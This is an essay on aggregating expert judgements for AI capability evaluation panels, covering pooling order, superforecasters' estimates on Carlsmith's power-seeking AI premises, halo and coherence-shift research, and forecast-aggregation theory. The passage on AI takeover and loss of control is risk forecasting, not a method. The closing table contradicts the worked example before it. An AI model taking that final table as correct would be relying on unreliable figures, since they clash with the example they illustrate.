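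Averaging the steps first doesn't always give the higher number. If one expert gives 0.9 for both steps and the other gives 0.1 for both, their verdicts are 0.81 and 0.01, with an average of 0.41, but multiplying the averaged steps still gives 0.25. In general, for two steps *a* and *b*,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance of *a* and *b* across the experts.

The covariance is negative when the experts disagree about what the main obstacle is, and positive when some are pessimistic and others optimistic about everything. It is −0.16 and +0.16 in the two examples.

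Taking the median for each step can understate the experts' estimate of the risk, whereas averaging the steps exaggerated it for the original pair. If a third expert joins them and gives 0.1 for both steps, the median for each step is 0.1, and the product of the medians is 0.01. But two of the three experts put the whole attack at 0.09, so the median verdict is 0.09. The product of the medians is lower because each step seems hard to two of the three experts.

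### Dependence between steps

The right number depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose the second pair of experts, the optimist and the pessimist, disagree about whether a criminal group is skilled. A skilled group would succeed at each step 90% of the time, and an unskilled group 10% of the time. The organiser doesn't know which expert is right, so she gives each a weight of one half, which makes the probability that the first step succeeds 0.5.

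The probability of the second step is conditional on the first succeeding, and that success is evidence that the group is skilled. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the group is skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability that the second step succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, which is the average of the two experts' verdicts. The organiser's figure of 0.25 is too low because the organiser gives the two experts equal weight at the second step, even though the first has succeeded.

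The same correction works for the first pair of experts. After a successful first step, the expert who gave it 0.9 should get nine times the weight of the expert who gave it 0.1. The pooled probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Multiplying this by the first step's pooled probability of 0.5 gives 0.09, which matches the pooled verdict. An organiser can therefore publish a pooled figure for each step without contradicting the pooled verdict, if she weights each expert's answer to a later step by the probability that expert gave to all the earlier steps succeeding.

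The argument changes if the experts' answers differ because of careless errors rather than different theories of the attack. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a true probability of 0.5, so the whole attack has a probability of 0.25. Three experts each make unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 at each step, and each expert's errors on the two steps have a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying each expert's two estimates and then averaging the products gives 0.27 on average. Averaging the estimates for each step and then multiplying gives about 0.257 on average, because averaging removes part of each expert's error before the multiplication. If the errors at the two steps are independent, neither order is biased and the difference in accuracy is small.

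An organiser can't work out which case she is in from the numbers alone, but she may be able to from the experts' written reasons. In SaferAI's pilot study, for example, the two groups held different theories about the attackers, so averaging their estimates separately for each step would mix the two theories.

### Long chains and long lists

Small errors compound over a long chain of conditional steps. If each of ten steps has a true probability of 0.98, the whole chain succeeds 82% of the time. An expert who dislikes extreme numbers and writes 0.9 for each step gets 35%. Forecasters call this kind of underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy. It also occurs when someone forgets that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded, or leaves out other routes to the same result. SaferAI's six-component cyberattack scenario is vulnerable to the same errors.

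Multiplying probabilities along a chain lowers the estimate for whichever outcome requires every step, so the verdict depends on how the question is framed. In *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that a well-known argument about AI risk may bias readers towards low estimates because it lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. He would ask instead what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, someone who thinks catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and gives each a probability of 0.5, would put the probability of catastrophe at about 3%. If they instead listed five things that must go right for safety and gave each a probability of 0.9, they would get a 41% probability that at least one goes wrong.

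Lists of alternatives raise the opposite worry, that the total will be too high. An expert might say that criminals have a 10% chance of getting into a company's network. If she is asked separately about stolen passwords, software flaws, dishonest employees and any other route, she might say 5%, 5%, 4% and 4%, which add up to 18%. Naming a route brings it to mind and makes it seem more likely, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Adding the figures also double-counts any attack that uses two routes. But the higher total may be more accurate if the expert had forgotten about dishonest employees when she gave her first answer.

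Asking for a single figure also introduces bias. Joe Carlsmith, whose argument Lifland was reviewing, accepted in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that his chain of premises might suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy. But he replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true at once, and he did not think giving up on splitting claims was a solution. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. A panel could use the same check. If the estimated danger changes a lot when the organiser merges two steps or asks about the chance of safety, the estimate depends too much on how the questions are asked.

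### Forecasts through Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's argument is the best-documented case in which forecasters judged both the individual steps and the overall conclusion, though it comes from long-range forecasting rather than a capability evaluation. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, splits the possibility of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

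The company Good Judgment then put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each premise in the table assumes the earlier ones are true. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

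| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses control to them | 40% | 5% |
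| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' pooled probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their median probabilities for the individual premises. Part of this gap could come from multiplying medians, if different forecasters put the main obstacle at different premises. The gap doesn't show that forecasters' intuitive answers were higher than their own premise estimates implied, because they may have reached their overall figures by multiplying. Checking this would require multiplying each forecaster's premise probabilities and comparing the result with that forecaster's overall answer.

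Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a separate question about catastrophe from out-of-control AI. They gave it a 6% chance by 2200 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, and a 40% chance that AGI will exist by then. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than the 1% from the premises. But this question covers 130 more years and defines the systems differently, so the two estimates may be consistent.

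Lifland's own numbers are closer together. His premises multiply to about 30%, and his direct estimate, which covered a broader set of outcomes, was about 35% to 40%. The difference is in the direction he warned about, but one person's numbers aren't enough to establish how large the bias is.

Another group, Samotsvety (2022), gave only direct forecasts, although most of its members had at least read Carlsmith's report. Its eleven forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070, at 38%. Both figures are far above the superforecasters' 1%, but most of the difference seems to come from who was answering and what exactly counted as a catastrophe, rather than from multiplying premises. The superforecasters' direct answer to a question like Samotsvety's second was also much lower, at 6%. Samotsvety's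 members ranged from 4% to 98% on that second question.

Samotsvety pooled its forecasts by removing the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The choice of average matters when forecasts are far apart. For the optimist and the pessimist above, with verdicts of 81% and 1%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 17%, while the ordinary average gives 41%.

The premises were more useful for showing where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed than for settling the overall probability. The superforecasters' overall figure was lower than Carlsmith's (1% against 5%), but they gave higher probabilities to the first three premises, whose product was 42% for them and 21% for him. They were far more sceptical about the last three, whose product was 0.5% for them and 25% for him. Carlsmith also regards the final premise as largely a question of ethics. An organiser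 might reasonably leave it out of the forecast, because a record of accurate predictions does not make someone especially qualified to answer it.

### Numbers that only make sense together

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports a case in which pooling each part separately produced nonsense. The study is about wargames, in which a referee decides whether a player's action succeeds and there is no correct answer to check against. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and had AI systems referee them again. For each action, the referee sets a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

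One version used a panel of four AI judges from different developers. On one action, their answers were as follows.

| Difficulty | Modifier | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +3 | 11 | 50% |
| 11 | +3 | 8 | 65% |
| 17 | +9 | 8 | 65% |
| 12 | +6 | 6 | 75% |

Epstein first took the medians of the difficulties and the modifiers separately. For this action, that gives a difficulty of 13 and a modifier of 4.5, a pair that no judge proposed. The difficulties alone also suggest that the second and third judges seriously disagreed, although they gave the action exactly the same chance of success. Epstein therefore switched to calculating the action's chance of success from each judge's numbers and taking the median, which is 65% here.

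The two methods gave different rulings on 307 of the 378 actions, with an average difference of 1.98 points of difficulty and a maximum of 7. A different ruling doesn't always change what happens in the game; for example, a roll of 18 succeeds whether the target is 8 or 10. The study, a preprint, has no ground truth, so it can't show that either method is more accurate. The argument for the second method is that a difficulty can't be interpreted without its modifier.

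Two auditors on a capability panel can agree about what a novice could achieve with a model's help and still give different sub-scores. One might give the help a low mark for completeness because it leaves out a step, and a high mark for ease of use because the rest is simple. The other might treat the missing step as a problem of use and reverse the two marks. The organiser should then pool their estimates of what the novice could achieve, since their sub-scores differ only because the rubric is unclear about missing steps.

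Epstein also tested how much freedom to give a judge. When a judge could only adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, running the same judge again changed 2.9% to 6.1% of the outcomes, depending on the model. When the judge set the difficulty alone, 13.5% to 15.9% changed. This is expected, because a judge tied to a fixed starting number should vary less, and a rulebook can be consistently wrong. But the result suggests a compromise for capability panels, in which the organiser calculates a provisional verdict from the premises and auditors can depart from it if they write down why.

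### Choosing an order

Pooling by sub-question is the better choice when the verdict follows from the sub-questions' answers by a rule that everyone accepts, the auditors judge each sub-question on its own evidence, and they are usually right about each one. It also suits a panel whose members know about different sub-questions. If the model is dangerous only when every premise holds, this method also misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms.

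An organiser should work out each auditor's verdict before pooling across auditors when an auditor's answers make sense only as a set. This applies to Epstein's difficulties and modifiers, and to conditional steps when auditors have different attacks or kinds of attacker in mind. This order is also safer when any one of several routes would be enough for harm, or when auditors disagree about how the parts fit together. An auditor who thinks the list of steps omits an easier route can account for it in her own verdict, but pooling answers about the listed steps would miss it.

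The organiser can calculate both results from each auditor's separate answers. She should choose the official order before she sees the answers. Otherwise, she could pick whichever result suits the release date. If the results differ, she should find out which answers cause the difference before relying on either result.

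## Can the stages of an auditor's reasoning be separated?

Sub-judgements are separable when each rests on its own evidence rather than on the verdict the auditor already favours. An organiser can test for this with two conditions. To apply them to the running example, we can divide an auditor's reasoning into four stages. The first three are sub-judgements: what the model said, whether it is correct, and whether a novice could use it. The fourth is the verdict on whether that amounts to meaningful uplift.

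The first condition is that changing the evidence for one stage changes that sub-judgement but not the others. Suppose half the auditors receive a note saying that a specialist ran the model's code and it worked, while the other half receive a note saying it failed. The two groups should disagree about whether the help is correct, and therefore about the verdict, but agree about what the model said. They should also agree about whether a novice could use the help, provided the question is "if the help is correct, could a novice use it?" Without the "if" clause, an auditor who thinks the code is broken would rightly say no.

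The second condition is that once we know an auditor's sub-judgements, the evidence tells us nothing more about her verdict. For sub-judgements *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, evidence *E* and verdict *V*,

P(*V* | *S*₁, *S*₂, *S*₃, *E*) = P(*V* | *S*₁, *S*₂, *S*₃).

Two auditors who give the same three answers should be equally likely to find uplift, even if one read a dull transcript and the other an alarming one. If auditors who read the alarming transcript find uplift more often, something outside the three questions has affected their verdicts. It could be a bias or a good reason that the organiser forgot to ask about.

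An auditor who copies her verdict into every sub-judgement fails the first condition but meets the second perfectly, because her sub-judgements always predict her verdict. A close match between her sub-judgements and her verdict is therefore no evidence that she judged the parts separately.

### Impressions that colour every score

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on ratings of particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. He acted warm and enthusiastic in one, and cold and distrustful of his students in the other. On an eight-point scale, students who saw the warm interview rated his likeability 5.48 on average, and those who saw the cold one rated it 3.18. Most students who saw the warm interview also found his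 appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. Their ratings of his mannerisms and accent differed in the same direction.

He might have smiled more when he was acting warm. To check, the researchers showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. Without sound, the researchers could not check his accent, which he may have softened in the warm interview.

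On a capability panel, a fluent and confident explanation might similarly earn a higher mark for correctness than a clumsy one with the same content. But high marks on several criteria don't prove a halo effect, because a stronger model is likely to be both more correct and easier to follow. Low marks on everything can also come from a habit of scoring low, as they probably did for the stricter expert in FUSE. To test for a halo effect, an organiser needs an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

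### Conclusions that change the evidence

A coherence shift happens when people revise their reading of the evidence to fit the conclusion they are forming. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied this with an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company, sues an investor, Jack Smith, over a critical message he posted online shortly before the company collapsed. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the message was true, whether it caused the collapse, what Smith's motive was, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Students rated similar stand-alone claims, mostly about other companies and people, before seeing the case, and rated the claims again after giving a verdict. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5 (favouring Smith) to 5 (favouring Quest).

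In the first experiment, after excluding six students who changed their minds, the researchers had 26 verdicts for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before the case, students who would later side with Quest had a mean score of 0.37, and those who would side with Smith had −0.20. Afterwards the means were 1.42 and −1.56. Only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive before the case, compared with 20 afterwards. All the students had read the same facts and arguments, so new information alone can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. Three quarters of the students were highly confident in their verdicts.

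The third experiment comes close to a direct test of the first condition. The researchers gave 64 students the same case with one of two histories for Smith. In one he was a constructive critic of companies, and in the other he had a record of harming and libelling them. As expected, this changed the score for motive, from −2.75 with the good Smith to 1.83 with the bad one. Quest won 28% of the verdicts with the good Smith and 78% with the bad one. But the scores on the other points moved too. Their average went from 0.01 before students read the case to −0.71 afterwards in the good Smith group, and from −0.27 to 0.93 in the bad Smith group.

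Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since a man with a record of libel is more likely to have posted another false message. But his character has no bearing on whether the law should regulate speech online or whether the internet resembles a newspaper, so these two points are the cleanest tests. Taken individually, the differences between the groups on these points were not statistically significant. The students then judged a dispute at another company, which did not involve Smith and shared only the newspaper analogy with the first case. Those who had read about the bad Smith were more favourable to the side using that analogy, even on the unrelated question of who deserved credit for the company's profits, though that difference was only just significant.

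Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, used the same lawsuit to find out when the shift happens. They measured it with Cronbach's alpha, which is near zero when answers are unrelated and approaches 1 as they become more strongly correlated. In one experiment, they told students to put off their decision until another judge had ruled. Alpha was −0.25 before the students read the case, 0.74 afterwards, and 0.80 after the verdict. In another, they told students only to memorise the arguments and did not mention a decision. Alpha still rose from 0.08 to 0.70 before the students were asked for a verdict. A control group of 25 students who answered the first questionnaire twice, without seeing the case, showed no such shift.

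These students were not experts, and the lawsuit had no right answer, so the experiments can't show whether the shifts made anyone less accurate. They do show that an auditor may interpret the record to fit a conclusion before she knows she has reached one. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* also reports that when people changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed too. A capability panel usually judges one model at a time, and Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found that people evaluating a single new option show a similar bias, interpreting later information to support their first leaning.

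Some stages may be easier than others to protect from the influence of the auditor's verdict. Criminal investigators tend to consider evidence less reliable when it contradicts their main hypothesis, and *Elasticity in evaluations of criminal evidence* (Ask, Reinhard and colleagues, 2011) reports that this happens more with witness testimony than with DNA evidence. On a capability panel, auditors can check what the model said against the transcript, and can often check whether it was correct by running the code. Whether a novice could use the help is more open to interpretation, so the verdict is more likely to influence that judgement.

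### What people can say about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students in the instructor experiment whether liking or disliking the instructor had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson asked another 56 students whether these qualities had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said the qualities had made them like him less. Since only his warmth differed between the interviews, these students seem to have reversed cause and effect.

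In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review published the same year, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known example, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that the review was very widely cited, yet nobody had built a research programme on it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

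A shopper may not know that position influenced her choice but still know that one pair felt softer to her. Similarly, an auditor can report that she noticed a missing step and thinks a novice would stall there, even if she can't say how much it affected her verdict. An organiser should therefore ask what the model left out and where a novice would stall, rather than how the auditor reached her verdict.

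An organiser who wants to know what influenced an auditor can compare her explanation with her verdicts. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then report how they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer each person's method from the choices, then compared that method with the report. With enough verdicts from one auditor, an organiser could likewise compare the weight she says she gives to missing steps with the weight estimated from her verdicts.

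### Does explaining a judgement improve it?

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested in two experiments whether having to explain a judgement makes people reason in clearer stages, even if their explanations are imperfect. They found no improvement in accuracy and no change in strategy.

In the first, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as leg length and number of spots. They made 250 estimates and learned the right answer after each. On 20 of these trials, one group had to explain its estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it. A second group had to say how much each feature contributed to the total, which is close to asking for sub-judgements. A third group did neither. The groups were about equally accurate. On a later test with new bugs, the results were five to six times as likely if the instructions made no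 difference as if they did. Most people in the third group judged a bug by its resemblance to bugs they remembered, and the extra tasks did not get the other groups to weigh up the features instead.

In the second experiment, with 110 people, toxicity was a weighted sum of the features. If explaining encourages people to weigh each feature consistently, it should have improved their estimates. But the results on the final test were about 11 times as likely if explaining did not improve estimates as if it did. People who gave better explanations did not make noticeably better estimates. Explaining made people slightly less confident just afterwards.

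These results don't rule out a benefit from explaining estimates on a capability panel. People explained their estimates only after making them, and on fewer than one trial in ten. They also received constant feedback, which auditors don't get. Some earlier experiments had found that people judged better when held accountable for their process than for the outcome. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that accountability for outcomes may have made people's judgement worse. If so, a developer should worry more about pressure on its auditors over the release date than about a lack of written justifications. Written reasons still help an organiser understand a disagreement, as in SaferAI's pilot study, but she shouldn't assume that writing them makes auditors more accurate.

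### Keeping the answers apart

Telling auditors to ignore their overall impression is unlikely to work, because they may not notice its influence. The organiser can change the procedure instead.

The organiser should first fix the questions, before anyone sees the model's output, so that neither she nor the auditors can add questions that suit the emerging answer or drop those that don't. She should also state in the questions what to assume, for instance that the model's help is correct and that the novice has nobody to consult. Coherence shifts can still occur with fixed questions, as they did in the lawsuit experiments.

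The next step is to record each answer before the verdict, because a verdict can distort an auditor's memory of what she thought earlier. In Holyoak and Simon's second experiment, 18 students tried to recall their original ratings a week after deciding the case. Those who had sided with Smith remembered a mean score of −1.32, but their actual mean was −0.30. Those who had sided with Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With so few students, the difference between the two groups' recollections fell just short of statistical significance.

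An auditor should answer each question as soon as she has read the evidence for it, and only then receive the rest. Waiting until she has read everything would be too late, even if she answers before giving her verdict, because most of the shift in the lawsuit experiments happened while people were reading. She can answer some general questions before she opens the record. For example, the organiser might ask how often beginners recover when a set of instructions leaves out a step, and later check whether her judgement of this particular novice fits her general view.

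Hiding earlier answers stops an auditor from adjusting new answers to match old ones and stops her colleagues from copying her, but it is a weak remedy on its own. Students in the lawsuit experiments handed in their first questionnaire before answering a second, which presented the questions in a different order. Each student's answers were still consistent with one another because they all came from one reading of the whole case.

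The strongest remedy is to give the stages to different raters, since evidence that a rater never sees can't influence her. For example, students who watched the silent videos couldn't tell that the instructor was being cold, and their ratings of his appearance no longer depended on it. On a capability panel, one specialist could check the model's commands without knowing who had asked for them. A teacher of beginners, told to assume that the instructions work, could then judge whether a novice could follow them.

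This arrangement needs more experts, and someone has to decide what each of them sees. It also leaves nobody able to notice when the questions have missed something important, so one or two auditors could read the whole record after the others have answered. None of these steps prevents an auditor from deliberately misreporting what she believes. Whether she does so depends on her incentives.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

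The Mediating Assessments Protocol combines several of these steps. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed it for business decisions such as whether to buy another company, and they describe it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). A mediating assessment is a rating of one important attribute, made before anyone discusses the decision as a whole.

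The decision makers first choose a few attributes to assess. The team investigating the purchase writes a chapter on each one and ends it with a rating based only on the facts in that chapter. The board then goes through the chapters in order, and members consider each rating individually and then as a group. They discuss the purchase as a whole and vote only after all the ratings are on display. They stop early only if they find something that rules out the purchase, such as accounting fraud.

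For recurring decisions, the protocol recommends rating by comparison with known cases. An investor would ask whether a founder's technical skill is comparable to that of the few founders the firm rates highest on it. A capability panel could similarly compare a new model's help with that of earlier models. This would also reduce differences in what experts mean by a rating such as 20.

The evidence for the protocol comes mainly from hiring, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. In 1956, while serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with scores on six attributes. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than an intuitive evaluation from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining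 it with the scores gave the best predictions.

Structured interviews differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of rating attributes separately. For business decisions, the article describes one venture capital firm that has adopted the protocol. Its members believe it has improved some of their investments, but according to the article, "Quantitative effects will take years to assess."

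The protocol aims to meet the first condition of separability but deliberately gives up the second, because the final vote can draw on intuition as well as the ratings. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights, partly because these can't account for interactions between attributes. Kahneman's results with recruits support letting experts give an intuitive verdict at the end. However, the protocol has the team rate how strongly the evidence in each chapter supports or counts against the purchase, which encourages people to think about the decision when they should be thinking about the attribute. To reduce this risk, a capability panel should ask about the attribute itself, with questions such as "Is the help correct?"

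### What separation could lose

An experienced auditor may recognise danger as a whole rather than in stages, as a chess player recognises a strong position. If so, her sub-judgements could be explanations she makes up afterwards, and a formula based on them would leave out what she knows.

Hoffmann and colleagues' first study, in which a bug's toxicity came from multiplying its features rather than adding them, gives this objection some support. People who judged new bugs by their resemblance to ones they remembered were more accurate than people who weighed up the features, although the researchers had chosen the training examples partly to favour memory. But asking people to explain their estimates or break them down did not reduce their accuracy. The participants had also seen the right answer 250 times, while an auditor almost never learns whether her verdict was right. She is more likely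 to have developed reliable intuition about a single stage, such as where beginners get stuck, than about uplift as a whole.

Another objection is that some sub-questions are as hard as the original. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* about a different problem, using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI will be safe. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One proposed solution is to split such a task into parts that people can check, but one part might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a specially trained model is to the behaviour of a future system. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole task.

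Bowkis and colleagues conclude that splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but say that nobody yet knows how often this holds in safety research. In the running example, it probably holds for correctness, which a specialist can test. It may not hold for whether a novice could use the help, because that question contains most of what makes uplift hard to judge. Judging correctness separately would then improve that part of the verdict but not the hardest part.

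They also point out that the uncertainties in the parts are often correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all miss the danger if it were false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. The combined conclusion can therefore be far too confident even if nobody makes a mistake within any one study.

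Even if the stages can be separated, an auditor can judge each one only on its own evidence and still be wrong about all of them, if the evidence for every stage rests on the same false assumption. Giving the stages to different raters doesn't help if they all accept that assumption. Bowkis and colleagues mention a technique from safety engineering that might help, mapping how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. An organiser could begin by having each auditor list the assumptions behind each answer and looking for any that recur.

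### Testing a panel's own data

The simplest test is modelled on the lawsuit experiments. The organiser asks auditors the sub-questions in general terms before they see the record, again after they have read it, and once more after they give their verdicts. If auditors who read the same record diverge on every question, each shifting towards answers that support her own verdict, their sub-judgements are probably not separate. A few people who answer the questions twice without seeing the record can serve as a control group.

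To test the first condition properly, the organiser needs two versions of a record that differ only in the evidence for one stage. She randomly assigns each auditor to one version and compares the two groups' average scores. The differences on a ten-point scale might look like this, using invented numbers:

| Evidence changed | What the model said | Correctness | Use by a novice, if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
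| Specialist's test of the code | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Harmless trial with novices | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

If a panel can separate the questions, changing one piece of evidence should cause large changes only in the scores for the matching question. Changing the evidence from the code test moved the scores for use by a novice by 1.2 points, 40% as much as it moved the scores for correctness. Changing the evidence from the novice trial had a smaller effect on the correctness scores. Before testing a panel this way, the organiser should ask someone outside it whether the changed evidence is legitimately relevant to the other questions. For example, broken code might reasonably suggest that the model would also answer a novice's follow-up questions badly.

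A panel of three can't run this test on one record. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a one-point difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 63 ratings of each version. Three auditors would have to rate about 42 records each, and no auditor could see both versions of a record. Comparing each auditor's scores with her own average would reduce that number. If a small panel finds no significant spillover, the stages may still influence one another, so the organiser should report the range of effects consistent with the data.

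To test the second condition, the organiser can change something that shouldn't matter to any stage, such as whether the model's tone is dull or menacing. She asks each auditor for the probabilities of correctness, use by a novice, and uplift, then multiplies the first two. Suppose auditors who read the dull version and auditors who read the menacing one both give 0.8 and 0.4, a product of 0.32. If the first group puts the chance of uplift at 0.32 and the second puts it at 0.45, the tone has affected the verdict without changing the sub-judgements. Yes-or-no answers would make this test unreliable, because they don't show how sure each auditor is.

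When the changed evidence does bear on a stage, the organiser must take more care when comparing auditors who gave the same answers. An auditor who marks the help as correct after reading that the code failed is probably quicker to see danger than one who gives the same mark after reading that it worked, so their verdicts may differ because of temperament rather than the evidence. Having each auditor rate many records lets the organiser allow for such differences.

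If the scores for use by a novice keep changing with the evidence about correctness, the organiser should put the questions about correctness and novice use to different people on the next panel. Until then, she should not treat one auditor's answers to both as independent pieces of evidence.

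## Which additional questions recover information that final ratings hide?

Even when auditors judge every question carefully and report honestly, their final ratings can leave out information the organiser needs. Suppose a model has written a program in two parts, which run together only if they need the same version of a software library. Auditor 1 knows which version the first part needs, and Auditor 2 knows which version the second part needs. Neither knows which version the other part needs, so each puts the chance that the program works at 50%. Together they know enough to tell whether the program works, but the organiser can't work this out from two ratings of 50%.

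Neyman and Roughgarden show that in cases like this, no combination of final estimates can improve on the prior, the estimate everyone would give before seeing any evidence. Their guarantees therefore need an assumption about how the experts' evidence is related. The experts in their model reason perfectly, report honestly and share the same prior, but the organiser doesn't know what evidence each expert has seen. They measure a rule for combining estimates by how much it reduces expected squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction that all the experts' evidence together would allow.

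One possible assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that, on average, an expert's evidence helps no more when the organiser already has other experts' evidence than when she has none. With *k* experts, following one picked at random then achieves at least 1/*k* of the possible improvement, but no rule can guarantee more. The proof uses a method for splitting a secret. With three experts, a random draw decides whether one, two or all three would have to pool their evidence to learn the answer, and any smaller group knows nothing. Averaged over the draw, each expert added to the pool contributes a third of the possible improvement, so returns don't increase. But two times out of three, no expert knows anything alone, so they all report the prior and the organiser has nothing to combine.

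A stricter assumption, projective substitutes, rules out such cases. Roughly, it requires that sharing one expert's evidence with everyone never makes one group of experts worse at predicting another group's estimate. Under this assumption, averaging the estimates of three or more experts guarantees at least one and a half times as much improvement as choosing one expert at random.

| Experts | Random expert | Average | Limit for any rule, prior unknown | Extremised average, prior known |
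|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

Except for the limits in the fourth column, these figures are guaranteed shares of the possible improvement. They fall as the panel grows because a larger panel can know more in total, which raises the standard they are measured against. Extremising means moving the average further from the prior. If the prior is 10% and the average is 20%, extremising by a factor of 1.5 gives 25%. This helps because each expert has evidence that the others lack, and averaging dilutes it.

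### Better rules for the same answers

In some settings, recent rules for combining experts' final estimates are close to the best possible. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies two experts who each give a probability for a yes-or-no event. It measures regret, the expected squared gap between the combined forecast and the best forecast possible from both experts' evidence. It mostly assumes that the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying situation is fixed.

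In the standard version of this problem, Chen and colleagues' rule, which adds up the forecasts on a log-odds scale, has a worst-case regret just under 0.0226 by their numerical estimate. No rule can get below about 0.0225, the regret from always missing the best forecast by 15 percentage points. In a harder version, where the underlying situation makes the event more or less likely without settling it, their rule's worst-case regret is 0.0255, and no rule can get below about 0.0234. If the experts' evidence can be related in any way at all, the organiser cannot guarantee a better result than by ignoring both experts and always saying 50%.

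A better formula would therefore improve results little on this problem, but asking a different question can still help. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) compares ways for an expert to report a quantity between 0 and 1. Its formulas, which assume diminishing returns, give the following results for three experts when the organiser uses the best rule for each kind of report.

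| What each expert reports | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the organiser guesses 0.5) | 0.250 |
| A range with an 80% chance of containing the answer | 0.250 |
| The median | 0.222 |
| A range with a 30% chance of containing the answer | 0.194 |
| The mean | 0.167 |

An 80% range can be useless because very different beliefs can produce the same range. In the extreme case, where the quantity must be 0 or 1, experts who give 1 a 15% chance and experts who give it an 85% chance would both report a range from 0 to 1. A very narrow range, on the other hand, doesn't distinguish weak evidence from strong. Song and colleagues have not tested their rules on real forecasts, and the worst case may be rare. SaferAI's method already asks for a best guess as well as a range, which seems wise, though the organisers should tell experts whether "best guess" means the mean or the median.

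### One more question

Frongillo and colleagues overcome the limits on final estimates by asking experts about each other. In their simplest example, the true answer is the sum of independent pieces of evidence, called signals. Each signal is zero on average, so an expert adds up the signals she has seen and counts the rest as zero.

Suppose Expert 1 has a private signal of 2, Expert 2 has a private signal of −1, and both have seen a common signal of 3. The true total is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. Expert 1 reports 2 + 3 = 5, and Expert 2 reports −1 + 3 = 2. The organiser, who sees only the 5 and the 2, can't tell how much of each report comes from the common signal.

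| Common signal | Expert 1's private signal | Expert 2's private signal | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
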